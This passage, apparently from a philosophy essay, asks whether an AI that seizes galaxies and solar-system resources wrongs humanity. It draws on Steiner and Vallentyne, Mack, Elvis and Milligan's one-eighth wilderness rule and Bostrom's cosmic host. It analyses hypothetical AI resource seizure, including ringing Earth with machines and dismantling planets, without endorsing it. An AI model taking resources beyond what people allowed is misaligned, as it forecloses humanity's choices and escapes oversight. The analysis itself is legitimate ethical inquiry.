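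A boundary-respecting AI avoids the post's main objection because, by assumption, it honours the property people already have. But that property doesn't include any galaxies. A share entitles its holder to part of what the company owns, and these theories disagree about whether the company owns what its AI finds in Andromeda.

### People who don't exist yet

Most of the people the AI shuts out have not been born. If rights protect people's choices, as libertarians have usually thought, someone who doesn't exist yet has no rights that anyone could violate now. Steiner and Vallentyne find this hard to accept. If you set a time bomb today that will certainly kill a person who comes into existence tomorrow, you seem to wrong that person, even though they had no rights when you set it.

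Steiner and Vallentyne say that people who will never exist, by contrast, have no claim to be created, however wonderful their lives would be. Bostrom argues that each second of delay loses trillions of potential lives. That may be an enormous loss of value, but on Steiner and Vallentyne's view the AI can't wrong the people who would have lived around other stars and now won't.

That still leaves many claimants. If Earth supports ten billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for 80 years, about 10^17 people will be born into a universe with no unowned resources left. Dividing the same low count of stars equally among them would give each person about 8,000.

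An event as large as the AI's expansion would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries nearly everyone alive would be someone who otherwise wouldn't have existed. Those people can't complain that the taking made them worse off. This defeats a complaint based on Nozick's comparison, but not one based on equal shares. Steiner and Vallentyne ask whether people get a fair share, and someone born in the year 3000 can fail to get one even if they wouldn't have existed without the expansion.

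The AI might also fill the galaxies with something good, such as vast numbers of happy minds, and the universe may then contain more value than people would ever have put there. Suppose someone takes over a village green without asking and builds an excellent hospital on it. The villagers can be glad of the hospital and still object that nobody consulted them. Their objection carries less weight than it would if the building were useless, and the same seems true of humanity's objection to the AI.

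### Leaving seven-eighths alone

Some people think humans and machines should both leave most of space unused. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2019) propose that humanity should use at most one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable material while economic growth remains exponential. Their principle covers planets, moons, asteroids and comets, but not the Sun.

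By their estimate, an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times all known iron ore reserves on Earth. But growing a millionfold takes only about 20 doublings. If the use of iron in space grows by 3.5% a year, roughly its rate on Earth since the Industrial Revolution, it doubles every 20 years and reaches an eighth of the belt's iron in about 400 years. Three more doublings, taking 60 years, would use up the rest. The icy bodies beyond Neptune would add about 60 years, and the much more distant Oort cloud about 80.

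The one-eighth mark is a tripwire meant to leave people enough time to stop. It gives three doubling times of warning, so the number of years depends on how fast the industry grows. An AI whose machines doubled every year would go from using an eighth of the belt to using all of it in three years. To give 60 years' warning at that rate, the tripwire would have to be set at 1/2^60 of the belt, or about two tonnes.

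The principle therefore gives little protection against an AI, but the reason behind it still applies. Elvis and Milligan want restrictions in place early, before anyone has an interest in opposing them. They base this on a duty to people who will live within about the next 500 years, so their argument doesn't depend on duties to people in the distant future or on a theory of who owns asteroids.

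Other conservationists go further and hold that people have obligations towards planets and moons themselves. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site? (2025)* describes proposals of this kind, modelled on the US Wilderness Act and the Antarctic Treaty. On this view, dismantling Mercury would be wrong even if everyone on Earth voted for it. An AI that did so might take something people had a duty to protect, even though they were not entitled to use it.

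An AI that seized seven-eighths of the solar system and guarded it as a wilderness would conserve it as Elvis and Milligan recommend, but would also prevent people from later deciding to use it. Elvis and Milligan would drop their limit on use if growth stopped being exponential, but the AI might not.

### Options as part of the boundary

If foreclosure is a wrong, one could try to extend the boundary rule to forbid it by counting people's future options among the things their boundary protects. The nearest precedent is a case from the libertarian philosopher Eric Mack, which Steiner and Vallentyne discuss. People form a ring around someone without touching her, so she can't move without pushing one of them, which she has no right to do. Mack concludes that even people who claim no property must not use the world in ways that severely disable another person's ability to act in it.

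This suggests a modest addition to the boundary rule. An AI could surround Earth so densely with its own machines that no spacecraft could leave without hitting one. The original rule seems to permit this if the machines stay clear of existing spacecraft, but Mack's principle would forbid it. The AI could easily comply by leaving gaps, yet still take all the resources in space before people reached them.

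To protect the galaxies themselves, the rule would have to forbid any act that removes an option from somebody without their consent. Almost everything people do would break it. Building a house on an empty plot stops everyone else from building there, and burning a barrel of oil stops anyone from burning it later. The first people to settle a valley on Mars would violate the boundaries of everyone else who might have wanted to settle there.

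Requiring everyone's consent wouldn't help, because most of the people affected don't exist yet. Steiner and Vallentyne make this objection to theories on which everyone jointly owns nature, since nobody can get the agreement of people who live at other times. A rule that required such agreement would keep both people and the AI out of the galaxies forever.

A limit on size would be more workable. For example, nobody could take more than a millionth of the reachable universe until people had agreed how to divide it. This would not restrict ordinary human projects, but it would still allow an AI to take 20,000 galaxies. It would also allow a swarm that captured the Sun's entire output, because the Sun is one star among at least 10^21. The solar system would need a much stricter limit, because a tiny share of the universe is enough to dominate everyone on Earth when it is that close.

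The rule would also bind human governments and companies, as it should if the objection is to foreclosing others' options and not to machines. But it would no longer be a boundary in Critch's sense, because removing an option that someone never used doesn't intrude on them. Somebody would also have to choose the fraction, defend it and enforce it over enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years.

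### Whether it was ever humanity's decision

The foreclosure claim also assumes that the decision would otherwise have been humanity's. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) says that humanity probably isn't alone and that much more powerful minds may already set norms for the cosmos. This "cosmic host" might consist of advanced civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or whoever is running the simulation if we live in one. Its members could coordinate by predicting each other's choices, even if they never meet.

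Bostrom suggests that such norms, if they exist, might let a newcomer use some of the resources within its reach for its own purposes. Neither humanity nor its AI would then be free to decide how everything within reach is used. An AI that took it all could wrong the host as well as humanity, and a human civilisation that did the same could also wrong the host.

Bostrom also suggests that the host might prefer newcomers whose goals are easy to satisfy. He thinks human values are mostly like this, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. The host would then have a reason to prefer people, or an AI with similarly modest goals, to an AI that wanted every star.

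This is very speculative, as Bostrom's draft makes clear, and nobody knows what the norms would permit. He lists several ways influence over them might be divided, including one vote per civilisation and one vote per joule of free energy. Taking another billion galaxies would give the AI no extra votes under the first scheme, but under the second, each star it took would give it more influence over whether taking them was right. Bostrom warns against insisting on whichever scheme we happen to find fairest.
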